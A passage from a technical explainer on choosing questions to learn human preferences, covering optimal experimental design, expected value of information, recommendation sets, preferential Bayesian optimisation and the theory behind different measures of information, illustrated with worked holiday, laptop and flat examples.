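The equivalence fails for comparisons because an answer is one of two choices, so the posterior is not Gaussian, and an unexpected answer changes its width differently from an expected one. The Fisher information also depends on θ through the factor p(1 − p). The usual approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian whose precision is S⁻¹ plus the Fisher information at the current estimate of θ. It works well after many answers but can be poor early on. For instance, a single comparison can yield at most 1 bit, but with p(1 − p) set to its maximum of ¼, the approximation gives more than 1 bit once the standard deviation of the system's beliefs about the reward gap exceeds 3.5.

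### Designing for an unknown θ

The system needs to know θ to choose the best questions, but θ is what the questions are meant to estimate. Han and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Graßhoff and Schwabe that the best set of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model can depend strongly on the unknown rewards.

In the reply-length example, a wrong guess about θ can lose most of the information. The 300-word pair is best if θ is 0.8. If θ is 0.2, that pair gives 19% of the information the best pair for that value would give, because the person hardly notices the difference. If θ is 2, it gives 20%, because the answer is almost certain.

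Statisticians have three standard remedies. A plug-in, or locally optimal, design treats the best current estimate of θ as the true value. A Bayesian design averages the criterion over the prior, usually after taking its logarithm so that no single θ dominates. A minimax design optimizes the criterion for the worst case among the plausible values of θ. Chau and colleagues mention an R package, ICAOD, that computes all three for nonlinear models.

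Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.8 or 2. For each value of θ, the table gives the information from each design as a share of the maximum possible at that value.

| Questions | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in for 0.8: all pairs differ by 300 words | 19% | 100% | 20% |
| Best single length on average: 230 words | 11% | 91% | 47% |
| One third each at 120, 300 and 1,200 words | 41% | 48% | 40% |

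The mixed design never does very well, but it gives at least 40% whichever value is true. A plug-in design can also improve as the system re-estimates θ after each answer and uses the new estimate to choose the next pair. EIG avoids the circularity by averaging over the prior from the start, but it is harder to compute.

### Designs as distributions over questions

In general, a classical design assigns each candidate query q a weight π(q), with the weights adding up to 1, and the system asks each query in proportion to its weight. The average matrix per question is then M(π), the weighted sum of xxᵀ. Finding the D-optimal weights is a convex problem, so any locally optimal design is also the best overall. Directly choosing a whole number of times to ask each query is a much harder combinatorial problem.

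The system then has to round the weights. In an example from Chau and colleagues with 17 permitted car engine settings, a 20-run design reached 99.6% of the criterion value for the ideal weights.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the D-optimal weights are also G-optimal, so the design that shrinks the plausible region most also minimizes the worst-case prediction variance. They also showed that a design is optimal exactly when this worst-case variance, the largest xᵀM(π)⁻¹x over the candidates, equals the number of features d.

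The value xᵀM(π)⁻¹x is the rate at which log det M(π) rises as we add weight to query x. For any weights π, the π-weighted average of these values is d. If some query has a value above d, moving weight towards it improves the design, and if none does, no improvement is possible.

In the ten-question example, d is 2. With equal weights, the length and formality questions both have a value of 2, so the design is optimal. With three length questions and seven formality questions, the length question has a value of 3.33 and the formality question 1.43, so the system should ask more about length. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the theorem geometrically, with an optimal design corresponding to the smallest ellipsoid that contains every candidate x.

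With d features, an optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different queries, however many candidate pairs there are. For 10 features, that is at most 55.

The theorem also shows when random selection fails. Suppose 1,999 of 2,000 pairs differ only in length and one differs only in formality. Random selection picks the formality pair about once in 2,000 questions, whereas D-optimal weights give it half of the questions. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which the number of questions needed under uniform sampling grows with the size of the pool.

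The theorem assumes that the information from each question is fixed. For comparisons, it still holds for any single guess of θ, because we can multiply x by the square root of p(1 − p) and apply it as before.

### Recent uses in preference learning

Mukherjee and colleagues extended the theorem from single questions to lists. In their method, Dope, each query is a prompt with K candidate answers, and the person ranks all K. They avoid the circularity by replacing the terms that depend on θ with a lower bound that is the same for every list, so the system can compute all the weights before anyone answers.

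For pairs, this amounts to dropping p(1 − p) and scoring a question by xxᵀ alone. They assume that features and θ both have length at most 1, so the reward gap is at most 2 and p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25. Within that range the shortcut does little harm, and they found no benefit for pairs from a more adaptive design. With gaps up to 6, p(1 − p) can fall to 0.0025, a hundredth of its maximum, and the shortcut would favour pairs whose answer is almost certain.

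Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 prompts with five answers each from Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot replies, and described each prompt-answer pair by 100 features. Dope needed 150 rankings to match the ranking accuracy that the best alternative reached with 500. It needed 300 rather than 1,000 on 2,000 prompts with two answers each from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 60 rather than 100 on artificial data. But the researchers generated the rankings from a Plackett-Luce model (the extension of Bradley-Terry to whole rankings) fitted to the datasets, so the response model was exactly right, which it would not be with real people.

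Schlaginhaufen and colleagues applied D-optimal design to a learner that must try out behaviours before it can ask about them. In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole, the learner asks which of two runs is better. It gathers a batch of pairs, then repeatedly selects the pair that most increases the determinant of the information matrix. It stops when the determinant reaches the value it would have if the learner asked about every pair in the batch once. This can take far fewer questions than there are pairs. The criterion discourages redundant pairs because it accounts for those already chosen.

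They also drop p(1 − p), and as a result their bound on the learner's total loss during training grows with the square root of κ, the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). If the reward gap can reach 6, κ is about 405 and the bound is ten times looser than if every gap were close to zero.

In the experiments, a program answered the questions according to the task's built-in reward. Over ten runs, the version with optimal design performed best and needed the fewest answers. In the variant that only explores during training, no version used more than 150 comparisons, while a standard learner with direct access to the reward consulted it about 4.9 million times. This gap mostly reflects how little feedback the task needs, since all the comparison-based versions came close to the standard learner. The benefit of optimal design is the smaller reduction in answers relative to the other comparison-based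 versions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also note that in the worst case any method must ask a number of questions proportional to the length of training.

Han and colleagues choose comparisons for their effect on the trained language model. They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Their criterion is

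minimise the trace of I(θ) · M(π)⁻¹

where M(π) is the matrix for a single average question under the design, again without p(1 − p), and I(θ) is the Fisher information of the model's own output distribution. An error in θ counts for more if it changes what the model writes. They prove that, up to constants, this number divided by the number of labels bounds the shortfall of the trained model from above and below. No other way of using the same labels could therefore do better than by a constant factor.

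The plug-in estimate for the unknown θ is the model's parameters before preference training. DPO penalises the model for moving far from that starting point, so it is a reasonable guess, and the loss from using it is provably limited by a factor that depends on the distance moved. In simulations, the plug-in design did almost as well as one based on the true θ. Pairing the replies that the starting model was most likely to write did badly.

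In a first test with a real language model, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews using 175 comparisons selected from 1,000 prompts. Over 30 repetitions, the selected comparisons gave a better balance between writing positive reviews and staying close to the original model than the first 175 did. In a larger test, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on half or 60% of 160,800 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's data. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' replies with the replies people had preferred in the dataset, and the selected pairs gave a higher win rate at all three randomness settings tested.

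That larger test compared the criterion with taking the first pairs in the file. Beating this baseline shows that the choice of pairs matters, but not that the criterion works better than a simpler rule such as choosing a varied set. People provided the labels, unlike in the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues and by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, so the result does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model being correct.

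## Expected value of information

EIG and the classical criteria score a question by how much we expect to learn about θ from the answer. When the system will use the answers to choose something for the person, we can instead score a question by how much we expect it to improve that choice. The utility in the general recipe is then the reward the person gets from the final choice.

### The value of a better decision

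Let r(d, θ) be the reward that a person with preferences θ gets from option d. Without asking anything, the system does best by picking the option with the highest expected reward, which is worth

V = max_d Σ_θ p(θ) · r(d, θ)

If it asks a query q first, it can pick a different option after each answer. Averaging over the answers gives the posterior expected utility (PEU) of the query:

PEU(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) · max_d Σ_θ p(θ | y, q) · r(d, θ)

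The expected value of information (EVOI) is the difference between the two:

EVOI(q) = PEU(q) − V

In the holiday example, each trip has an even chance of being the right one, so the best booking without a question is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. After the destination question, the assistant books the trip the person named, which is right 80% of the time and so is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The EVOI is therefore 8 − 5 = 3. After the seat question or the twin-hotel question, both trips are still worth 5, so each of these questions has an EVOI of 0.

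| Question | Best booking after asking | EVOI | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat (always truthful) | 5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Destination (80% accurate) | 8 | 3 | 0.278 bits |
| Twin hotels (random) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant knew θ, it would book the right trip every time. The right trip is worth 10, so perfect information is worth 10 − 5 = 5. No question can have a higher EVOI, because an answer helps the assistant only by giving it information about θ. If perfect information is worth less than the effort of answering, the assistant should book without asking.

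Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) for measuring information by its value to a decision. A measure built only from probabilities, he wrote, leaves out the consequences, so it cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker. Chajewska, Koller and Parr applied the idea to people's preferences in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). They put a probability distribution over a person's utility function and chose questions by their value for the decision ahead.

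Vendrov and colleagues also prefer EVOI to information gain for recommender systems, though they note that information gain is often easier to compute.

### Why a free question never hurts

EVOI cannot be negative for an ideal Bayesian, meaning a system whose prior and response model are correct and whose calculations are exact. Let d₀ be the best option before the question. The system can always ignore the answer and pick d₀ anyway. The posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, average back to the prior, so on average d₀ is still worth V:

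Σ_y p(y | q) Σ_θ p(θ | y, q) · r(d₀, θ) = Σ_θ p(θ) · r(d₀, θ) = V

Picking the best option for each answer does at least as well as always picking d₀, so PEU(q) ≥ V. The two are equal exactly when d₀ remains a best choice after every possible answer. A question can therefore give the system a lot of information and still have no value, as the seat question does.

The guarantee depends on the response model being right. Suppose the question confuses the person, so they name the trip they prefer only 30% of the time, while the assistant assumes 80%. The assistant follows the answer and expects a booking worth 8, but the booking is worth 3 on average, 2 less than if it had not asked.

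It also ignores the cost of asking. EVOI is in the same units as the reward, so we can subtract the cost of a question from it. *Active Collaborative Filtering*, a paper on recommenders that learn from many users' ratings, lists delay, bandwidth and mental effort among the possible costs. If the destination question has a cost of 1 to the person, its net gain is 2, so it is still worth asking.

EVOI therefore gives a system a reason to stop asking questions, which EIG does not. After one answer of "beach", the beach booking is worth 8. A second answer of "beach" would support the same booking, and an answer of "mountain" would make the two trips equally good. Neither answer would make the mountain trip the better choice, so the second question has an EVOI of 0, even though its EIG is 0.182 bits. Two more questions together would have a positive value.

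### The value of a set of options

Computing PEU directly takes a lot of computation. For every query, the system has to compute a posterior for each answer and then search the whole catalogue for the best option under that posterior. The shopping site with 1,000 cameras has 499,500 possible pairs to ask about. With two answers to each pair and 1,000 cameras to evaluate after each answer, the system has to compute about a billion expected rewards to choose one question.

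A result about recommendations removes most of that work. Many sites show several products at once and let the customer pick. We can score such a set by the reward the customer should get from whichever product they pick. This is the expected utility of selection (EUS) of a set S:

EUS(S) = Σ_θ p(θ) Σ_{a in S} P(a chosen from S | θ) · r(a, θ)

If the person never makes mistakes, they always take the best option in the set, so EUS is the expected value of the maximum reward:

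EUS(S) = Σ_θ p(θ) · max_{a in S} r(a, θ)

The same set can also serve as a query, with the person's pick as the answer. Its PEU is always at least as high as its EUS, because the system can recommend the option the person picked, which gives the EUS, or a better one if the rest of the catalogue has one.

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate the difference with Price and Messinger's example of four laptops, each with one score for battery life and another for speed.

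- **A:** battery 0.05, speed 1
- **B:** battery 0.5, speed 0.6
- **C:** battery 0.6, speed 0.5
- **D:** battery 1, speed 0.05

The customer is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a travelling executive, who cares only about battery life. B and C have the highest expected reward, 0.55 each. The table assumes that customers choose without error.

| Pair | Value if the customer keeps their pick (EUS) | Value if the site then recommends the best laptop (PEU) |
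|---|---|---|
| A and D | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 1 |
| B and D | 0.8 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.75 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 1 |

Every pair has the same EVOI as a question, 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, because either answer shows which kind of customer is choosing. But the pairs differ a good deal as recommendations. B and C are the two best laptops individually but the worst pair to offer, since neither suits either customer well.

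### The best set to offer is also the best to ask about

In this table, the best pair to offer is also among the best pairs to ask about. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that this always holds when answers are error-free. This is surprising because a good question should explore preferences that are still uncertain, rather than rely on current information as a good recommendation does.

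The proof relies on a way of improving any query. For a pair S = {a, b}, let a′ be the best option in the whole catalogue if the person picks a, and let b′ be the best option if the person picks b. The new pair is T(S) = {a′, b′}.

If the site asks about S, the person gets a′ or b′, depending on whether they picked a or b. If the site offers a′ and b′ directly, the person takes whichever they like more, which is at least as good. Therefore EUS(T(S)) ≥ PEU(S).

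Now let S* be the set with the highest EUS. For any other set S of the same size,

PEU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ PEU(S*)

The middle step holds because S* is the best set to offer, and the last holds because PEU is never below EUS. So no question of that size is better than S*. Substituting S* for S shows that its EUS and PEU are equal, so whatever the person picks from S* is already the best recommendation the site could make.

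In the laptop example, suppose the site asks a customer to choose between B and C. A customer who picks B must be a video editor, for whom A is best, and one who picks C must be an executive, for whom D is best. T therefore replaces B and C with A and D, and the EUS rises from 0.6 to 1.

A site can therefore use one display both to recommend and to learn. Viappiani and Boutilier note that this matters because customers may leave at any moment, so the products they see should be ones they might buy. When answers are error-free, their proof also shows that the site gains nothing by asking about products that do not exist, since T replaces any imaginary option with a real one.

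*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* extends the argument to other kinds of question. If the system will ask only one question with k possible answers, it can do no better than to ask which of k decisions the person thinks is best. Any question with k answers leads to at most k different recommendations, and a person who chooses without error does at least as well by picking among those recommendations directly.

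That result does not account for how hard the question is to answer. Vendrov and colleagues point out that comparing two complete products with many attributes can be tiring, or impractical over a voice interface, so they also developed questions that mention only a few attributes.

The theorem compares the value of questions when the system will act after one answer, and it assumes the system can show any set of the given size. A company choosing among pairs of chatbot replies it has already generated may not have T(S) available. If it picked the pair with the highest EUS, it could ask people to compare two excellent, nearly identical replies and learn almost nothing from their answers.

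### What noisy answers change

The theorem still holds under constant noise. Suppose the person picks the worse of two options 20% of the time. If we ask about {a, b}, then 80% of the time we end up with whichever of a′ and b′ matches the person's true preference between a and b, and 20% of the time we end up with the other. If we offer a′ and b′ directly, we end up with the better of the two 80% of the time. Switching to {a′, b′} therefore cannot lower expected utility, and the rest of the proof still works.

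The holiday example fits this pattern. Offering the person both trips has an EUS of 8, because they pick the right one 80% of the time. Asking about the destination has a PEU of 8 too.

The noisy case differs when both answers lead to the same best option, so that T(S) contains only one option. Without noise, the system can add any second option without lowering the set's value, but with noise a bad second option lowers it because the person sometimes picks that option. For example, if one option is worth 10 to everybody and another is worth 0, offering both is worth 8, while offering only the good one is worth 10. The theorem for constant noise therefore covers sets of *at most* a given size.

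The proof fails under the logistic model, where the error rate depends on the gap in reward. The improved options a′ and b′ may be closer in value than a and b were, so the person may confuse them more often. To limit the damage, Viappiani and Boutilier work out how much a noisy choice can cost. If two options differ in reward by z, a person with reliability β picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βz)) and loses z when they do. The expected loss is

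z / (1 + exp(βz))

For β = 1, the expected utility lost to choice errors is 0.19 at a utility gap of 0.5, 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.24 at a gap of 2 and 0.07 at a gap of 4. It peaks at about 0.279 at a gap of 1.28, where the person errs 22% of the time. The loss stays small because people seldom make large mistakes and lose little from small ones. For general β the peak is 0.279/β, and for sets of three options it is 0.463/β.

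This gives a weaker version of the theorem. A person who could choose between a′ and b′ without error would do at least as well as under any noisy question about a and b. A person with logistic noise does at most 0.279/β worse than one who chooses without error. So when the best pair to offer is used as a question, its value is within 0.279/β of that of the best possible pair.

Viappiani and Boutilier point out that a gap of 0.279/β is so small that a person would identify the better option only 57% of the time. In practice, noise usually causes a smaller loss than this. With β = 10, the average loss over all pairs of flats in a database of 187 student rentals was 0.009, compared with a bound of 0.028.

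But the bound should be compared with the value of asking, which can also be small. In another of their examples, a person chooses among five options with two features, and the best option without a question is worth 0.55. At β = 10, the best pair to offer is also the best pair to ask about, with an EVOI of 0.112. At β = 1, the best pair to offer has an EVOI of 0.005 and the best question has an EVOI of 0.020. The difference of 0.015 is far below the bound of 0.279, but it is three-quarters of the best question's EVOI. The best question at β = 1 compares two extreme options, each scoring zero on one feature, because such an unreliable person gives a clear answer only when the gap between the options is large.

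The holiday example has the same problem. With β about 0.14, the bound is 2.0, which is two-thirds of the destination question's EVOI. The guarantee is useful mainly when people answer fairly reliably relative to what is at stake.

### From a tree to a set

For each candidate question, a search by PEU finds the best recommendation for each possible answer. A search by EUS only scores sets. In the camera example, the site using EUS evaluates 499,500 pairs and never searches the catalogue under a new posterior.

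Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, give computing times for two catalogues.

| Method | 187 items | 506 items |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search by PEU | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Exact search by EUS | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Greedy search by EUS | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

The greedy method builds the set by repeatedly adding the option that raises the EUS most. Query iteration starts with a full set and applies T repeatedly until the EUS stops rising, but it can stop at a set that is not the best. For example, if the starting set contains only the current favourite, T returns the same set. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by sampling plausible people from the system's beliefs and starting with the options those people would like best.

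The researchers tested the methods on simulated people whose preferences were drawn from the same prior that the system used. When these people answered without error and compared two flats from the rental database at a time, the greedy method found the best flat in roughly 10 to 15 questions. With three flats per question and logistic noise in the answers, it needed about 5 questions at β = 20 and about 12 at β = 5. The greedy method chose its sets as if people made no errors, and the researchers found no advantage in accounting for the noise.

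Results were worse on the Boston housing dataset (506 items), with pairs and β = 5. The greedy method usually found the best item, but in a few runs it got stuck on a worse one. Query iteration did well in the same test. The researchers conclude that the guarantees for greedy search, which cover the value of the next question but not the result of a long series, may not be enough in practice.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

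The laptops and flats come from a list, but in other problems the options form a continuous space, such as all possible settings of a machine. Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches such a space for the option a person likes best by asking them for comparisons. It needs a probabilistic model of the person's hidden utility function and an acquisition function, which scores candidate queries (*qEUBO*, 2023).

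According to *qEUBO*, most earlier scores came from heuristic arguments without a proper basis in decision theory or information theory. For instance, one rule from 2010 picks the option with the highest estimated utility among those already shown, then uses expected improvement, a score from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, to choose the option to compare it with.

The alternative is the expected utility of the best option (EUBO). For two options it is

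EUBO(a, b) = E[ max( r(a), r(b) ) ]

where the average is over the system's current beliefs. This is the EUS of the pair for a person who makes no mistakes. Lin and colleagues introduced the score in 2022 for problems with several objectives, and *qEUBO* applies it to preferential Bayesian optimisation with sets of q options, where q is a number and not a query.

The usual model of the utility function is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any few points follow a joint bell curve. Under this model, EUBO has a closed form. Let m_a and m_b be the expected rewards of the two options, let s be the standard deviation of the difference in their rewards, and let z = (m_a − m_b)/s. Then

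EUBO(a, b) = m_a · Φ(z) + m_b · Φ(−z) + s · φ(z)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The first two terms favour options that look good, and the last favours pairs whose difference is uncertain.

Suppose the system's current best option has an expected reward of 6. The table compares three pairs the system could ask about. It assumes error-free answers, so EIG equals predictive entropy.

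| Pair | Expected rewards | s | EUBO | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite and a close variant | 6 and 5.8 | 0.5 | 6.12 | 0.93 bits |
| The favourite and a little-known option | 6 and 5 | 3 | 6.76 | 0.95 bits |
| Two little-known, unpromising options | 2 and 2 | 3 | 3.20 | 1 bit |

EIG ranks the unpromising pair highest because its answer is the hardest to predict. EUBO ranks that pair lowest, and ranks highest the comparison between the favourite and an option that could turn out much better.

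The knowledge gradient, an older score from Bayesian optimisation, is the expected rise in the highest posterior mean:

KG(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) · max_d m(d | y, q) − max_d m(d)

Here m(d) is the current expected reward of option d, and m(d | y, q) is its expected reward after the answer y. The formula is the same as EVOI when the system will finally pick one option for the person. To compute it, the system must update its beliefs for each possible answer and search the whole space again each time, whereas EUBO needs only current beliefs. By Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem, a pair that maximises EUBO also maximises the knowledge gradient when answers are free of error. The two scores can still rank other pairs differently, as the laptop table shows, and under logistic noise they can also have different best pairs.

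### A test with several objectives

Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, applied the score to choices with conflicting goals, such as a high return and a low risk. Usually no option is best on every goal. The Pareto set contains the options that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. This set can be very large, and a person has to find the option in it that they like best.

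The system models the person's utility with a Gaussian process and assumes logistic noise. It repeatedly asks the person to compare the pair of options with the highest EUBO. Huber and colleagues tested it on three standard artificial problems and one car cab design problem. Each run began with 2d + 2 random comparisons, where d is the number of decision variables, and continued with 50 chosen ones. A program answered according to a fixed utility function, without errors in the main tests.

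The researchers compared an interactive search of the whole space of options with a two-step method that first computes an approximate Pareto set and then limits queries to the options in it. They judged each method by its regret, the difference between the utility of the best option and that of the recommended one.

| Problem | Decision variables | Objectives | Comparisons (random + chosen) | Result |
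|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ7 | 5 | 3 | 12 + 50 | The precomputed set gave an early lead |
| DTLZ2 | 9 | 6 | 20 + 50 | The precomputed set led early, then stalled |
| WFG3 | 14 | 9 | 30 + 50 | Interactive search did better, by a wider margin |
| Car cab | 7 | 9 | 16 + 50 | The precomputed set led early, then stalled |

The precomputed set worked well with three objectives but became a poor approximation with more, and the system could not find the best options when its questions were limited to that set. Modeling the person's utility as a function of the objectives, such as return and risk, also generally worked better than modeling it as a function of the decision variables. There are usually fewer objectives, so the system has less to learn.

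These tests show that the method can find good options with 62 to 80 comparisons. They don't show that EUBO is better than other scores, because every version used EUBO to choose questions. Huber and colleagues rely for that claim on earlier work in which qEUBO did better than expected improvement.

In further tests, the simulated person made mistakes in about 15% or 30% of comparisons between options in the top 1%. Regret still fell, but more slowly. The researchers also added 64 artificial comparisons in which one option was better on every objective, to teach the model that people want more of each, and this improved results modestly.

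After the last question, the system can offer a menu instead of a single recommendation. It chooses the k options that maximise the expected utility of the best one. For k = 2, this expected utility is the EUBO score it used to choose questions. Huber and colleagues tried menus of 1, 4 and 16 options. Larger menus generally reduced regret, especially after few questions or with noisy answers, though each added option helped less than the one before. Their regret measure assumes that the person finds the best option on the menu, which is harder with 16 options than with 4.

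## What the information should be about

In the holiday example, EIG ranks the seat question first, while EVOI gives it zero value. Both scores come from the same formula but use different measures of uncertainty. The choice between them depends on how the answers will be used.

### One formula for both scores

Let W(p) be a number that measures how uncertain a belief p is. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, defined the information in an experiment as the expected fall in that number:

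Gain(q) = W(p(θ)) − Σ_y p(y | q) · W(p(θ | y, q))

When W is Shannon entropy, the gain is EIG. DeGroot expected experimenters to choose W based on how they would use the knowledge, and to derive it from the losses when they had a specific decision to make.

The uncertainty measure W should be concave, which means that a blend of two beliefs is at least as uncertain as the two are on average. *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a coin flip that decides which of two distributions to draw from. On average, an observer who knows the result of the flip should be no more uncertain than one who does not. Likewise, the prior is a blend of the posteriors that a question's possible answers would produce, so if W is concave, no question can have a negative expected gain.

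Every decision problem supplies a concave W, namely the expected cost of having to choose before knowing θ:

W(p) = Σ_θ p(θ) · max_d r(d, θ) − max_d Σ_θ p(θ) · r(d, θ)

The posteriors average to the prior, so asking a question does not change the expected value of the first term. The expected fall in W therefore equals the expected rise in the second term, which is the EVOI.

If the assistant's belief in the beach is b, its expected loss from not knowing the destination is 10 × min(b, 1 − b). This loss is 5 at even odds and falls by 3, to 2, once the person has said "beach". Plotted against b, the loss is two straight lines that meet in a peak at b = 0.5, while entropy is a smooth arch. This is why a second destination question has an EIG of 0.182 bits but an EVOI of 0. The second answer moves the belief from 0.8 to either 0.94 or 0.5, and both points lie on the same straight line, so the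 average loss stays at 2. Entropy has no straight stretches, so any answer that can move the belief lowers the average entropy.

A single answer can still make things worse, as when hearing "mountain" second raises the cost from 2 to 5. DeGroot's later paper *Changes in Utility as Information* allows the information in a single observation to be negative. It also notes that the link holds in reverse, so any suitably regular measure of this kind comes from some decision problem. This is because a concave curve is the lower edge of its tangent lines, and each tangent line can stand for a decision whose expected loss changes linearly with the belief.

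### Paying for a good report

EIG is the value of an answer when the decision is which belief to report and the reward is the logarithmic score described earlier.

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, developed this argument for scientists, who typically have no clear idea how useful their results will be. He showed that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a suitable set of decisions and a reasonable constraint on the utility. The constraint is that the utility of a report should depend only on the probability it gave to what turned out to be true.

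Only a logarithmic score satisfies both that condition and the requirement that honest reporting maximise the expected score. Let S(r) be the score for assigning probability r to the possibility that turns out to be true. A reporter with beliefs p₁, p₂ and so on chooses reported probabilities rᵢ that add up to 1 and maximise Σ pᵢ S(rᵢ). For honesty to be optimal, pᵢ S′(pᵢ) must be the same for every i. With three or more possibilities, this must hold for so many pairs of values that p S′(p) is constant, so S(p) = b log p + c. With only two possibilities, the honesty requirement is weaker and other scores satisfy it too.

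The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* interprets the constant b as the price of a bit, because an honest reporter's expected pay is −b times the entropy of its belief.

Other scores also reward honest reporting, and Abdulsamad and colleagues define the value of an experiment for any of them. EIG is the special case for people who want an accurate account of everything in θ and care equally about every part of it, unlike the person going on holiday.

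### When one question is better for every purpose

Some questions are better than others no matter what the answers will be used for. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that question A is at least as valuable as question B for every prior and every decision problem if and only if one could produce B's answers by randomly scrambling A's answers, without using θ.

Anyone who has A's answer can scramble it themselves, so they can do at least as well as someone who has B's. The harder half of the proof shows that if no scrambling of A's answer reproduces B's, then B is better for some decision.

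Suppose a vaguer version of the destination question gets the right answer 70% of the time instead of 80%. Randomly flipping the 80% answer one time in six gives the same accuracy (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7), so the vaguer question is never worth choosing. The twin-hotel question is worse than any other because you could reproduce its answers by flipping a coin. By DeGroot's construction, EIG, EVOI and every other score based on a concave W preserve these rankings, though some may give ties.

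Most pairs of questions have no such ranking. No scrambling of the seat answer imitates the destination answer, or the reverse, because they depend on different preferences. Two questions about the same preference can be unranked as well. Suppose the assistant can also ask whether the person likes swimming, and that every beach-lover says yes, as do half of the mountain-lovers. An assistant that books based on this answer is right 75% of the time, compared with 80% for the destination question. But a "no" proves that the person prefers the mountains, while either answer to the destination question leaves some doubt.

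For the ordinary booking, the destination question is better, with an EVOI of 3 against 2.5. Suppose instead that the only trip on offer is a mountain trip worth 10 to a mountain-lover and −90 to a beach-lover, and that the assistant may also book nothing. After the destination question, the assistant is at most 80% sure that the user is a mountain-lover, which is too low to risk the booking, so the question is worth 0. The swimming question leads to a safe booking a quarter of the time, so it is worth 2.5.

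Even with one fixed measure of uncertainty, the more informative of two questions can depend on the prior. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, ranks one experiment above another only if it leaves less expected uncertainty under every prior, so this ordering also leaves some pairs unranked. At even odds, the swimming question has an EIG of 0.311 bits about the destination, and the destination question has 0.278. If the assistant already thinks the mountains are 90% likely, the figures are 0.093 and 0.105, so the destination question is more informative.

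The table compares the criteria at even odds.

| Question | Predictive entropy | EIG about θ | EIG about the destination | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat (always truthful) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Destination (80% accurate) | 1 bit | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits | 3 |
| Twin hotels (random) | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimming (added here) | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits | 2.5 |

When the target is narrowed from θ to the destination, EIG no longer favors the seat question. EIG still differs from EVOI, though, because it ranks the swimming question above the destination question. An occasional "no" to the swimming question makes the assistant certain of the destination, which raises the question's EIG, but the value of the booking depends only on how often the assistant gets the trip right.

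### Choosing a narrower target

There are several possible targets between learning all of θ and serving one decision. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) lists the targets that existing scores use. Besides the parameters, these include which option is best, how good the best option is, both together, and the output of a procedure run on the unknown function.

A recommender can choose questions for the information they give about the best option. The camera site would ask the question that most reduces the entropy of its belief about which camera is the customer's favourite. This objective seems natural, but under it all mistakes count equally. Suppose two cameras are worth 8 and 8.1 to the customer, and the site does not know which is which. Finding out gives one bit of information about the favourite, but raises the expected value of the recommendation by only 0.05.

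Other systems will have to predict many choices that they cannot list in advance. A company's reward model, for example, must judge chatbot replies to prompts that nobody has written yet. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG) for such cases. The designer supplies a distribution p*(q*) over the questions on which predictions will matter. EPIG is the mutual information between the answer y to the candidate question and the answer y* to a question drawn from that distribution:

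EPIG(q) = E_q* [ H[p(y* | q*)] − Σ_y p(y | q) · H[p(y* | q*, y, q)] ]

Suppose the holiday assistant has to predict what the person will say if somebody else asks them the destination question. Two independent answers, each 80% accurate, agree 68% of the time, so the EPIG of asking is 1 − 0.904 = 0.096 bits. This is lower than 0.278 bits because the answer being predicted is also noisy. The seat question has an EPIG of 0.

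The gap between information about θ and information about predictions can be arbitrarily large. In an example from Bickford Smith and colleagues, θ is a smooth function on a line, and the system needs its values only at points between 0 and 1. It takes M noisy readings, at M, 2M and so on up to M². If M is 10, the readings are at 10, 20 and so on up to 100, too far apart for their information to overlap. Each gives half a bit about the function, for a total of 5 bits. As M rises, the total grows without limit, while the information about the interval from 0 to 1 shrinks to zero.

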